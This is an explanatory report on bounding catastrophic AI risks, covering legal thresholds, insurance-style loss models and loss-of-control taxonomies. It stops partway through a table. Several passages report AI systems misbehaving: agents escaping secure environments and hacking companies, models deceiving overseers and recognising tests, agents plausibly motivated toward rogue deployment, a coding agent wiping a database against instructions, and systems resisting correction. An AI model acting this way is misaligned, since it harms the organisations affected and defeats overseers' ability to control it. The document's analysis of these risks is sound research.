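# Can the scope, size and timing of catastrophic AI risks be bounded in advance?

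## What it would mean to bound a catastrophic AI risk

A catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that an advanced AI system will cause a disaster, or help someone to cause one. A terrorist might use AI to design a virus, or a system might escape its operators' control and keep damaging the networks it runs on. Bounding such a risk means arguing that some quantity, such as the number of deaths or the chance of the event within ten years, will not rise above a stated limit (an upper bound) or fall below one (a lower bound). A bound holds only as long as its assumptions do. Laws, companies and surveys use different thresholds of deaths or dollar losses for "catastrophic", but the problem of estimation arises with any threshold.

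Regulators, insurers and developers all ask how bad an AI catastrophe could be, but they need different answers. To set a price, an insurer needs to know the chance of a loss during the policy year and the spread of possible sizes. It can cap its payout by contract, but this doesn't reduce the harm itself. A regulator deciding whether a system is too dangerous to release needs an upper limit on the harm. A developer choosing between two safeguards may only need to know which removes more risk. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, add that governments need to know the size and spread of losses whenever the public ends up paying for them.

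After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that enforcing a threshold may require conservative, upper-bound estimates, while a lower bound or a rough direction can be enough to rank safeguards. They warn that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds. An analyst picks some scenarios, estimates the harm from each and adds up the results. The total leaves out the harm from every other scenario, so it falls below the true risk unless the estimates for the chosen scenarios are too high. Such methods are therefore least useful to the regulator, who needs an upper bound.

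### Five quantities

The question "how bad could it be?" combines several things that an analyst can try to bound separately. For example, suppose a ferry with a new hull design crosses an otherwise empty lake. It may carry at most 800 people, including crew, and its owner must scrap it in ten years.

| Quantity | What it measures | What the owner of the ferry can say |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which people, places, systems and kinds of harm an event takes in | Deaths among the people on board |
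| Severity | How much harm the event does, in a stated measure | At most 800 deaths |
| Persistence | How hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun | A sinking is over within a day |
| Probability | How likely the event is within a stated period | Unknown, since no such hull has a record |
| Timing | When the event could come | Some time in the next ten years, if at all |

The owner has a firm limit on severity but none on probability, so the expected number of deaths (the average over many imagined ferries of this kind) could be anywhere between 0 and 800. If an engineer then showed that the chance of a sinking in the ten years was at most one in 10,000, the owner could multiply the two limits and conclude that the expected number would be at most 0.08.

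In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) sort scenarios only by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). They decline to estimate how likely any scenario is. Such work can help emergency planners decide what to prepare for, but an insurer could not use it to set a premium, because that requires an estimate of likelihood.

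Some of these quantities depend on each other. A limit on the damage per day limits the total only if the number of days is also limited, so a ceiling on severity often includes an unstated assumption about how long the harm lasts. A probability means little without a time period. An event with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, independent of earlier years, has about a 63 per cent chance of happening at least once in a century.

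Scope is harder to bound for general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task) than for a ferry, because AI has no equivalent of a passenger limit. A small number of models underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, and a fault in one model can spread to everything built on it. An operator can narrow the scope of one installation by restricting its access. For example, a chatbot that answers customers' questions has fewer ways to do damage than a system with full access to a cloud-computing account. But this limits only that installation, and only while the restrictions hold.

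### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause using an AI system, such as when a criminal gang uses one to write malicious software. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system, though definitions differ on whether they could regain control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, classifies loss of control as a malfunction, separate from misuse.

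An analyst of misuse can begin with the attackers' aims, such as money, secrets or deaths, and with evidence of their budgets and skills from court files and incident reports. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the risk into the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per attack. Past attacks supply a starting value for each, and the analyst then estimates how far AI raises it. Jackson and colleagues expect data on unassisted attacks to become scarce as attackers work AI into their ordinary operations, which would make the starting values harder to find.

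Loss of control starts in the AI system and can happen even if everyone who built and used it meant well, so an analyst can learn little about the danger by studying those people's motives and resources. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it: the system has capabilities that could undermine human control, it tends to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so. An analyst would need to estimate the probability of each condition and of all three occurring together, without the long record of past cases that exists for burglary or fraud.

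The timing of the evidence is also a problem. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, point out that observers can fully see a loss of control only after the system can no longer be reliably contained, when it may be too late for prevention. Researchers therefore have to work from earlier signs, such as deception in controlled tests, but the inference from these signs to a disaster is weak. If a model deceives its overseers in a simulated office, the test shows that it can deceive, but does not measure how often it would do so elsewhere or how much damage would follow.

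The contrast with misuse is not absolute. A person can deliberately instruct a system to escape control, and the case then belongs to both categories. Some investigators also now study AI systems much as a detective studies a suspect. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, sorts its evidence on AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) into means, motive and opportunity. "Motive" covers whether an agent might attempt something harmful, which evaluators have to infer from its behaviour.

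The record is no longer empty. In *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) describe how agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure internal environments onto the internet and hacked into companies, including Hugging Face in July 2026. The harm in these cases began with the AI systems, so the cases provide a starting point for estimating how often such events occur. They are much weaker evidence about severity, because a handful of break-ins cannot show how large the largest such event would be.

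### Known odds, deep uncertainty and radical uncertainty

How firm a bound can be depends on what the person making it does not know. Someone who bets on a fair die faces risk in the narrow sense, because each of the six outcomes has a known probability of one in six. Anyone can therefore calculate the chance of losing ten times in a row.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a harder condition, in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot put probabilities on them. This is often called Knightian uncertainty, or deep uncertainty when no one can give the probabilities with reasonable confidence. For example, a couple who buy a house beside an empty field know that the council may leave the field alone, build a school on it or run a road across it. But they can't calculate the odds, because they have no record of what similar councils did with similar fields.

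In 2020 the economists John Kay and Mervyn King described radical uncertainty, in which people cannot even name some of the possible outcomes. Parents helping a child choose school subjects in 1985 could have listed many careers, but they would not have thought of making videos for people to watch on their phones. Carpenter and colleagues argue that frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) involves both Knight's kind of uncertainty and Kay and King's, because many of its possible harms have never happened and nobody has thought of them. Whether they are right, and how much follows if they are, is a separate question.

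The distinction affects how a risk can be bounded. The couple beside the field cannot say how likely the road is, but they can treat it as the worst item on their list and work out how much it would lower the price of the house. That gives them an upper limit on severity without a probability. This method fails when the list is incomplete, because a missing item may be worse than anything on it.

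A physical limit avoids this difficulty because it holds however the disaster happens. At most 800 people can die on the ferry, even if it sinks in a way no engineer has thought of. For deaths in an AI catastrophe, the obvious physical limit is the number of people alive, which is correct but too high to be useful to an insurer. A tighter limit would have to come from some fact about the system or its surroundings that stays true whatever goes wrong.

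### Counting events and adding up losses

Insurers have a standard way of combining how often harm happens with how large it is. Carpenter and colleagues take a simple version, the compound Poisson process, from insurance mathematics. Let $N(t)$ be the number of harmful events up to time $t$, and let $Z_i$ be the loss from the $i$-th event. The total loss $X(t)$ is their sum:

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

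If events arrive at random at a constant average rate $r$, and the sizes of the losses do not depend on how many there are, the expected total is the rate times the length of time times the average loss:

$$E[X(t)] = r \, t \, E[Z]$$

A firm that suffers a serious computer break-in once every five years on average, at an average cost of 50 million dollars, should expect two break-ins and a total loss of 100 million dollars over ten years. The actual total will vary widely from decade to decade. The chance of no break-in in a given decade is $e^{-2}$, or about 14 per cent. If the loss from each break-in follows an exponential distribution, the simplest choice, in which larger losses are steadily rarer, the standard deviation of the total (the usual measure of spread) is also 100 million dollars.

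The formula gives the probability that a loss will exceed a given size, not a maximum loss. If losses follow an exponential curve, about one break-in in 22,000 would cost more than ten times the average. That reassuringly low rate depends on the choice of curve. Another curve with the same average could make enormous losses far more common, and a few years of small break-ins would hardly help the firm tell which curve was right.

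Anyone who uses the calculation must first fix the scope by deciding which events count. They also need the rate at which events arrive, some reason to believe that this rate will hold steady, and the distribution of $Z$, which gives the chance of each size of loss given that an event has happened. Carpenter and colleagues treat the ability to specify this distribution as an essential precondition, since specifying it requires some idea of what could go wrong. The simple version also assumes that the losses are independent of one another.

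AI risks fit this formula poorly. Jackson and colleagues note that improvements in the underlying systems can suddenly shift the probabilities, so a rate measured last year may be a poor guide to next year's. Many products depend on a few AI models, which undermines the assumption of independence because one fault can cause many losses at once. The formula also has no separate term for persistence and treats each loss as a lump sum, so for a process that nobody can stop, the analyst must fold all the later harm into a single $Z$. Human extinction fits even less well, because it can happen only once and the formula allows for repeated losses.

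The same reasoning is much easier to apply to a drug that may damage the liver. Doctors know what liver damage is, how to detect it with laboratory tests or scans, and roughly what it costs the patient and the health system. $Z$ is therefore familiar, and the uncertainty is about $N$, the number of patients who will suffer the damage at a given dose. Trials and later reports from clinics supply the counts. Carpenter and colleagues contrast this with an AI-assisted biological weapon, where an analyst would have to ask what the weapon would be, how someone would use it and what range of losses would follow before asking how often this would happen. They also observe that medicine has this advantage because its standard vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems were developed over more than a century.

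Drugs can also cause harms that nobody anticipated. Doctors prescribed thalidomide for morning sickness in the late 1950s before anyone connected it with birth defects. The contrast with AI is therefore partly one of degree. But patients take a drug one by one, so even an unexpected injury shows up in individual cases, and the authorities can withdraw the drug. A single large event would provide no such series of smaller ones to learn from. Flood models have a similar advantage because, as Jackson and colleagues explain, analysts can check them against flood records. Analysts could check a model of an AI catastrophe this way only after the kind of event it is meant to help prevent had happened.

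### The state of assessment in 2026

Bengio and colleagues, who drew on evidence published before December 2025, find too little evidence on how to measure the severity, prevalence and timing of emerging AI risks. Developers cannot yet give solid, quantified assurance that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, whereas builders in older safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical standards of reliability. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave afterwards, a problem known as the "evaluation gap", and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The evidence is firmer for AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities than for loss of control, whose likelihood, nature and timing remain unclear. These findings concern the methods available at the time, and Bengio and colleagues do not argue that a sound estimate is impossible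 in principle. They also judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control from which recovery would be extremely costly or impossible. A few months later, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

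## Where laws, companies and surveys draw the line for "catastrophic"

Any estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe depends on what counts as one. Among definitions in use in 2026, thresholds range from 50 deaths to the death of a tenth of humanity, and the European Union's definition contains no number.

### The definitions

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. Its text, reproduced in the AI law archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to "the death of, or serious injury to ..." or to over $1 billion in damaged or lost property.

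The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

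The Act requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not ban models that pose such risks.

The original bill for New York's RAISE Act covered events that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or did at least $1 billion in property damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that aligned the Act with California's SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), has the same figures and conditions as SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

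The European Union's AI Act instead uses the term "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, has "a significant impact on the Union market" and can spread widely through the products built on them. The impact may come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, security, rights or society. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "risk" as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code names four systemic risks that every signatory must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Each company then defines its own tiers of risk and decides which are acceptable.

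Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish safety frameworks. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) examined the first version of Anthropic's framework, which the company has since replaced. That version defined a catastrophe as "large-scale devastation", such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly caused and that "wouldn't have occurred without it".

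Researchers who survey experts generally set the threshold higher. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines catastrophic harm as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. It reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which participants could revise their answers after seeing those of the group. The Forecasting Research Institute uses several thresholds. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has one question about an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and another about the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced AIRO, a dashboard of AI-generated forecasts, and one of its thresholds is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling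 for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives "several million fatalities" as an example of catastrophic harm.

| Definition | People | Money | Dollars per person | How harm counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (AGORA) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million | Single incident |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 (New York State Senate) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million | Single incident |
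| EU AI Act (European Union) | No figure | No figure | None | Significant impact that can spread |
| Anthropic's first framework (Kasirzadeh) | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions | About $10 million to $1 billion | Directly caused by a model |
| Delphi study (MIT) | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | $100,000 | Worst of ten kinds of harm |
| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | At least 50 deaths | $100 billion | $2 billion | AI-driven event |
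| AIRO, one of several lines (Forecasting Research Institute) | 100,000 deaths | $220 billion | $2.2 million | Cumulative harm from incidents |
| Global catastrophe (Forecasting Research Institute) | More than 10 per cent of people alive | No figure | None | Deaths within five years |

Every figure in the table is a minimum. SB 53, for example, puts a nerve-gas attack that injures 51 people in the same category as an engineered epidemic that kills 51 million. A probability for such a category therefore sets a lower limit on the expected harm but no useful upper limit. If a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance to an event that kills more than 1 million people, the expected number of deaths is above 100,000 but could be as high as about 800 million, a tenth of everyone alive.

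Asking forecasters about several thresholds helps a little. If a forecaster gives probabilities for more than 50 deaths, more than 100,000 and more than 800 million, we can see how quickly they think the chance falls as the size of the event grows, but not how far above 800 million they think the toll could go.

### Deaths against dollars

A definition that can be met by either a number of deaths or a sum of money treats the two as equivalent, so dividing the money by the deaths gives an implied price per death. For SB 53, this is $1 billion divided by 50, or $20 million per casualty, since the Act counts serious injuries along with deaths. The Delphi study's figures imply $100,000 per death and the expert panel's imply $2 billion, 20,000 times as much. For comparison, US federal agencies generally use a little over $10 million per life when they weigh the cost of a safety rule.

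Only the AIRO dashboard presents its deaths and damages as equivalent. Elsewhere, the drafters may have just picked two round numbers. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes an earlier version of SB 53 with a threshold of more than 100 people or $1 billion. By a later Assembly analysis, the number of people had fallen to 50 but the dollar amount had not changed. This doubled the implied price of a casualty from $10 million to $20 million, and the same thing happened in New York.

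The implied price matters because it determines which half of the definition an event will reach first. Let a definition require $D$ deaths or $L$ dollars, and suppose that a certain kind of disaster costs $c$ dollars for each person it kills. As the disaster grows, it reaches the money line after $L/c$ deaths. The money line therefore comes first whenever

$$\frac{L}{c} < D, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad c > \frac{L}{D}$$

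and $L/D$ is the implied price. Take a disaster that costs $5 million per death. Under SB 53 it becomes catastrophic at the 51st death, when the damage is only about $255 million. In the Delphi study it reaches $100 billion after 20,000 deaths, a fiftieth of the number in the definition. A reader who remembers only "more than 1 million deaths" will imagine a far larger event than some of those the experts may have had in mind.

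Many cyberattacks kill nobody, so only the financial threshold matters for them. An attack that did $30 billion of damage without any deaths would be 30 times California's threshold but well below the expert panel's. SB 53 and the New York State Legislature's amending bill both exclude lost equity value from damage. If an attack cost a company $400 million to repair and reduced the value of its shares by $50 billion, only the $400 million would count.

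### Which events count

The conditions attached to the numerical thresholds can exclude very large harms. SB 53 covers only risks that are "foreseeable" and "material". The first condition leaves out whatever nobody has thought of. The law doesn't say how probable a risk must be to count as material, so a developer who puts the chance of a disaster at one in 1,000 a year must decide whether that qualifies. Jackson and colleagues note that SB 53 and the EU AI Act also leave the methods of assessment largely undefined. California sets a much lower bar for harm that has already happened, requiring developers to report any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury to even one person.

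The list of model behaviours is narrow. If an AI system managing a power grid made an ordinary mistake and 60 hospital patients died, the deaths would probably fall outside the definition, because the system would not have helped with a weapon, committed anything like murder or escaped anyone's control. Yet cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure were the causes that the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters most often expected. SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, which would rule out many accidents with military AI.

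Another exclusion covers information that a model gives out if people could find it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). This is a rough test of marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what would exist without it.

#### Many small harms

The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, which the Forecasting Research Institute uses as a baseline for its forecasts. This is about 21 times the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53, but it combines many separate crimes, with and without AI. Even if AI had caused all the losses, the total would not count under SB 53, because the harm must come from a single incident. The AIRO dashboard adds up harm from separate incidents, so the same losses could count towards its threshold.

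SB 53 also does not define "incident", so the boundary between one incident and many is unclear. If a malicious program copied itself into 10,000 firms over a month and cost each of them $200,000, a lawyer could describe the $2 billion loss as the result of one incident or of 10,000.

#### Several models together

A gang might use one company's model to find a weakness in a bank's software, a second company's to write the malicious code and a third's to deceive the staff. Each model might have passed its own developer's tests. Kasirzadeh argues that a definition based on single models misses this kind of case, as well as slower harm from automation in many parts of the economy at once. If the gang could have replaced any of the three models with a rival product, the theft would have occurred without any one of them, so no model would meet the condition that the harm "wouldn't have occurred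 without it".

California's phrase "materially contribute" works better, since several models can all contribute to one harm. But each developer assesses its own models and may not foresee what they will do in combination with others. New York's bill lets a developer argue that another person, company or factor was responsible. The EU code goes further than either state by requiring signatories to consider collusion and other interactions between AI models as possible sources of risk. Even so, Chin points out that a harm caused by several interacting AI agents may not be traceable to any one of them.

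#### A theft through a hijacked tool

Suppose thieves spend months preparing to rob a cryptocurrency exchange, hijack one of the exchange's AI tools along the way and escape with $6 billion. They do everything else without AI.

The loss would be six times California's dollar threshold, and SB 53 counts intangible property. Whether the theft would qualify is much less certain. The tool would have to run on a frontier model, which under the Act means one trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The model would also have to act without "meaningful human oversight", and the Act does not specify whose oversight matters. If the thieves supervised the tool closely while its owners had no idea what it was doing, a court would have to decide whether the thieves' supervision counted. The third behaviour, evading control, is also an awkward fit, because outsiders took over the tool and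 it did not escape by itself.

The remaining question is how much AI contributed. If the thieves could not have reached the money without the tool, AI contributed materially to the whole loss, but if they had another way in, its contribution may have been close to zero. This judgment also affects estimates of future losses based on past ones. One analyst could record such a theft as a $6 billion AI loss and another could leave it out, and because so few large cases are on record, that decision could largely determine the average.

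### Harms without a natural unit

The Delphi study tried to put harms with no obvious unit, such as lost privacy and damaged democracy, on the same scale as deaths and financial losses. MIT FutureTech published the rubric, which describes five levels of severity for each of ten kinds of harm. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among the five levels according to how likely they thought each was between 2025 and 2030. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, they used the highest level that any of those harms reached. Four of the ten kinds are shown here in shortened form.

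| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Severe injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
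| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting over 1 million people, or worse | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance state | Global democratic collapse |

In the privacy column, the first few levels are defined by the number of people affected, and the later ones by a kind of society. Every level in the democracy column is defined by a kind of event. Both columns rank harms, but neither measures how much worse each level is than the one before.

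Each row also implies that its entries are roughly equally bad, which is sometimes hard to accept. A leak of 2 million customers' personal data is "severe", and so are an authoritarian takeover and an attack that kills half a million people. Because an event is assigned the highest level that any of its harms reaches, the leak makes it severe even if nobody is hurt. The implied price of a life also falls within the severe level, from $1 million at the lower end ($100 million or about 100 casualties) to $10,000 at the upper end ($10 billion or 1 million deaths). A loss of $50 billion has no level, since "severe" stops at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion.

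The top level combines severity with scope ("global") and persistence ("authoritarian lock-in", in the full rubric). The MIT study reports that 18 of 24 risks have at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but that outcome might be a million deaths, a financial collapse or a worldwide loss of privacy. The percentage therefore can't be converted into an expected number of deaths, or even a lower limit on one.

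The rubric has a reasonable defence. A study that counted only deaths and dollars would in effect treat lost privacy and authoritarian rule as harmless, which is harder to justify than a crude ranking. The ranking also lets the same expert compare one risk with and without extra safeguards, and that comparison depends less on whether the levels match across columns.

### The case for and against numerical lines

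Forecasters need an outcome that someone else can check later. Public records can usually settle a prediction that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, apart from disputes over what AI caused, but nobody could score a prediction that AI will "cause a catastrophe by 2050". With a numerical threshold, developers also know in advance what sort of event they have to look for. Clarity matters elsewhere in California's SB 53 too, where officials reviewing which developers the Act should cover must consider whether a developer can tell beforehand that it is covered and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

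A fixed line can also stop people from trading a grave risk against commercial benefits. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of intolerable risk in AI partly to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which rest on the view that some risks must be prohibited, not just managed. These bans are a better precedent for fixed lines in general, and for lines based on what a model can do, than for a line based on a number of deaths. An inspector can recognise a landmine without predicting how many people it will kill, but anyone applying a 50-death line to an AI model before its release has to make that prediction.

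Kasirzadeh's main objection is that there is no rigorous justification for drawing the line at 10,000 deaths rather than 100,000, or at hundreds of billions of dollars rather than hundreds of millions. Whoever chooses the number also decides how to value human life, and a company could argue for a higher one so that its own system falls into a lower risk category. The legislative history supports the point about justification, since California and New York both cut their figure from 100 people to 50, and neither number follows from any property of AI systems.

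Numerical thresholds are also more precise than the estimates they are applied to. An analyst who thinks that misuse of a model would kill or injure between 5 and 5,000 people cannot say whether the toll would be above or below 50, and a threshold of 100 would be no easier to apply. Thresholds are much more useful after an event, when investigators can count the casualties.

The European approach avoids an arbitrary figure and can cover harms that have no natural unit, such as mass manipulation. But "significant impact" leaves a great deal to judgement. Because companies write their own tiers, two companies could disagree about whether the same danger is acceptable. Kasirzadeh worries about the incentive to set a convenient threshold, which is at least as strong when a company sets the threshold privately.

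Kasirzadeh proposes that international groups of researchers, ethicists, economists and policymakers justify the thresholds and decide how often to review them. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion will stay until the legislature changes them. At 3 per cent annual inflation, the $1 billion threshold would fall in ten years to about $744 million in today's money.

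## How severe and how lasting a loss of control could be

California applies the same threshold of 50 casualties whether a weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model causes them. Some definitions of loss of control require the harm to be lasting, because they count an event only if people have no clear way to recover from it.

### Two definitions and a deleted database

The EU's code of practice describes loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* uses the term only for cases where nobody controls the AI systems any longer and there is "no clear path to regaining control".

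Stix and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compare the two definitions using a real case. In 2025 a coding agent wiped a live database after its user told it not to change anything. A literal reading of the European definition includes the case, because the user could not reliably direct the agent. The other definition excludes it, because regaining control was simple.

Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters of the European code meant to include such accidents. The code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market, and one lost database does not. This reading is sensible, but it leaves the lower limit vague because the code doesn't quantify "significant". A bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sets an even lower bar. Its definition includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction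 or programming", which would cover many ordinary faults.

The choice of definition changes every estimate built on it. Under the broad definition, events are frequent and mostly minor, so an analyst can count them and work out a rate. The narrow definition leaves hardly any events to count, and each would be enormous. A forecaster could therefore put the chance of a loss of control next year at nearly 100 per cent under the broad definition and at almost zero under the narrow one.

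"No clear path" is also hard to apply during an event. In one scenario that Stix and colleagues discuss, a security AI locks administrators out of systems that hospitals and ports depend on. At first nobody can see how to regain control, but people eventually take the systems offline and slowly recover. The same event could therefore meet the definition early on and no longer meet it once people find a way to recover.

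### Apollo Research's three classes

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies to find out what researchers mean by loss of control. They found 40 scenarios that explained in causal detail how an outcome would come about and fitted at least one of four published definitions of the term. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost, and four of those end in human extinction.

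The taxonomy's two axes are severity and persistence. Interrupting a harm means stopping the AI system from doing more damage and stopping whatever it has already started. If a system had released a virus, for example, switching it off would not stop the resulting epidemic.

Neither axis has a natural unit, so Stix and colleagues use economic cost as a proxy for both. Larger disasters tend to cost more, and so do longer ones, as research on blackouts, heatwaves and recessions suggests. Each axis runs from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale, with $1 at 0 and $550 trillion at 100:

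$$\text{position} = 100 \times \frac{\log_{10}(\text{cost in dollars})}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$$

A tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points anywhere on the scale. Stix and colleagues then divide events into three classes, whose boundaries they describe as inexact:

- **Deviation** is harm that people can contain easily and that costs less than about $1.4 billion, or 62 on the scale. In 2011 a US government risk assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and the higher figure adjusts this for inflation.
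- **Bounded loss of control** is great damage that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- **Strict loss of control** is harm of the greatest severity that nobody can ever reverse, such as extinction. The other four scenarios belong here.

None of the 12 scenarios is a Deviation, so Stix and colleagues infer that Deviations, including the deleted database, should not count as loss of control. This inference is weak because people who write scenarios about AI disasters have little reason to describe minor events.

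| Outcome | Estimated cost | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | Average of $600 trillion, from a value of $50,000 per life, and $487 trillion, the world's total wealth |
| Pandemic as deadly as the Black Death | $120 trillion | 2 to 2.8 billion deaths at $50,000 each |
| Shutdown of an automated economy | $16.7 trillion | Fall in world output from 1929 to 1932 |
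| Pandemic that causes worldwide chaos | $14.4 trillion | Cost of COVID-19 |
| Security AI that paralyses US infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole country |
| Conflict between the US and China | $5.5 trillion | Estimates for a conflict over Taiwan |
| Blackouts in the US and the EU | $2.26 trillion | 5 to 15 per cent of demand unmet for three months |
| Email assistant that makes people anxious | $6.3 billion a year | Medical costs for 2.74 million more anxious Americans |
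| Theft by an AI system | $3 billion | "Billions of dollars" in the original scenario |

Stix and colleagues say the costs on their graph range from $30 billion to $550 trillion. The table, from their appendix, includes two scenarios whose costs fall below that range.

### How firm the upper limit is

Stix and colleagues found persistence too difficult to estimate separately in dollars, so they used the same dollar estimate on both axes. All 12 points therefore lie on a diagonal line, and the second axis adds no information. A short war could kill millions of people in an afternoon and then end, while a program that copied itself between home computers for 50 years might be impossible to remove but do very little damage. These events belong in opposite corners of the graph, but the method would leave both corners empty whatever the literature contained.

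The estimates also count only part of some long-lasting harms. The scenario about an automated economy involves "decades of economic dislocation", but its estimated loss of $16.7 trillion is only 15 per cent of one year's world output. Stix and colleagues call the figure extremely conservative. If output stayed 15 per cent lower for 33 years, the loss would come to about $551 trillion, ignoring growth and any discount for later years, which is more than the estimated cost of extinction.

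The price put on a life matters even more. The $50,000 figure comes from a 2004 estimate by the American judge Richard Posner, while US federal agencies use a little over $10 million. At $10 million per life, a pandemic that killed 2 billion people would cost $20,000 trillion, about 36 times the scale's upper limit of $550 trillion. That limit therefore depends on the price chosen, unlike the limit on deaths, which is the number of people alive.

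The method also affected which scenarios were included. Stix and colleagues left out 28 of the 40 because the outcomes were too vague to quantify or so uncertain that a single figure would have meant little. They acknowledge that extinction was easy to include because its scale is clear, since everyone would die. Its appearance in four of the 12 remaining scenarios is therefore not evidence that it is likely. The omitted scenarios could lie anywhere on the scale, and some may be hard to quantify because the damage would spread in ways that nobody can trace.

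Stix and colleagues also left out human disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer determine their own future, including cases where they lose influence gradually. Two of the extinction scenarios come from arguments about disempowerment, but only the extinction was assessed. The philosopher Leonard Dung argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity and that extinction was the most likely form this would take, while Joseph Carlsmith called extinction "one salient route" to disempowerment. A permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future is an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies, and someone who thinks it worse than extinction would place it above the top of the graph.

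### What experiments have found

These estimates assume that a loss of control has happened. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI systems have the abilities and tendencies to cause one, using 19 experimental studies. It defines loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system, which is close to the European definition. It then narrows the definition to systems that seek power and resist correction, which excludes cases where people voluntarily hand over decisions.

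From earlier writing on the subject they took eight properties that could contribute to such an outcome. Three of the authors separately rated each study for each property it tested, and the majority decided. They considered three kinds of validity:

- construct validity, or whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure
- content validity, or whether it covers the whole of the property
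- external validity, or whether the result would hold outside the experiment

They rated each kind as reasonable, in need of caution or insufficient. If any rating was insufficient, they called the study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, they called the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the result, if most ratings were cautious, and "highly plausible" or "highly implausible" if most were reasonable. They then combined the studies for each property.

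| Property | Meaning | Studies | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting without supervision | 3 | Weakly plausible |
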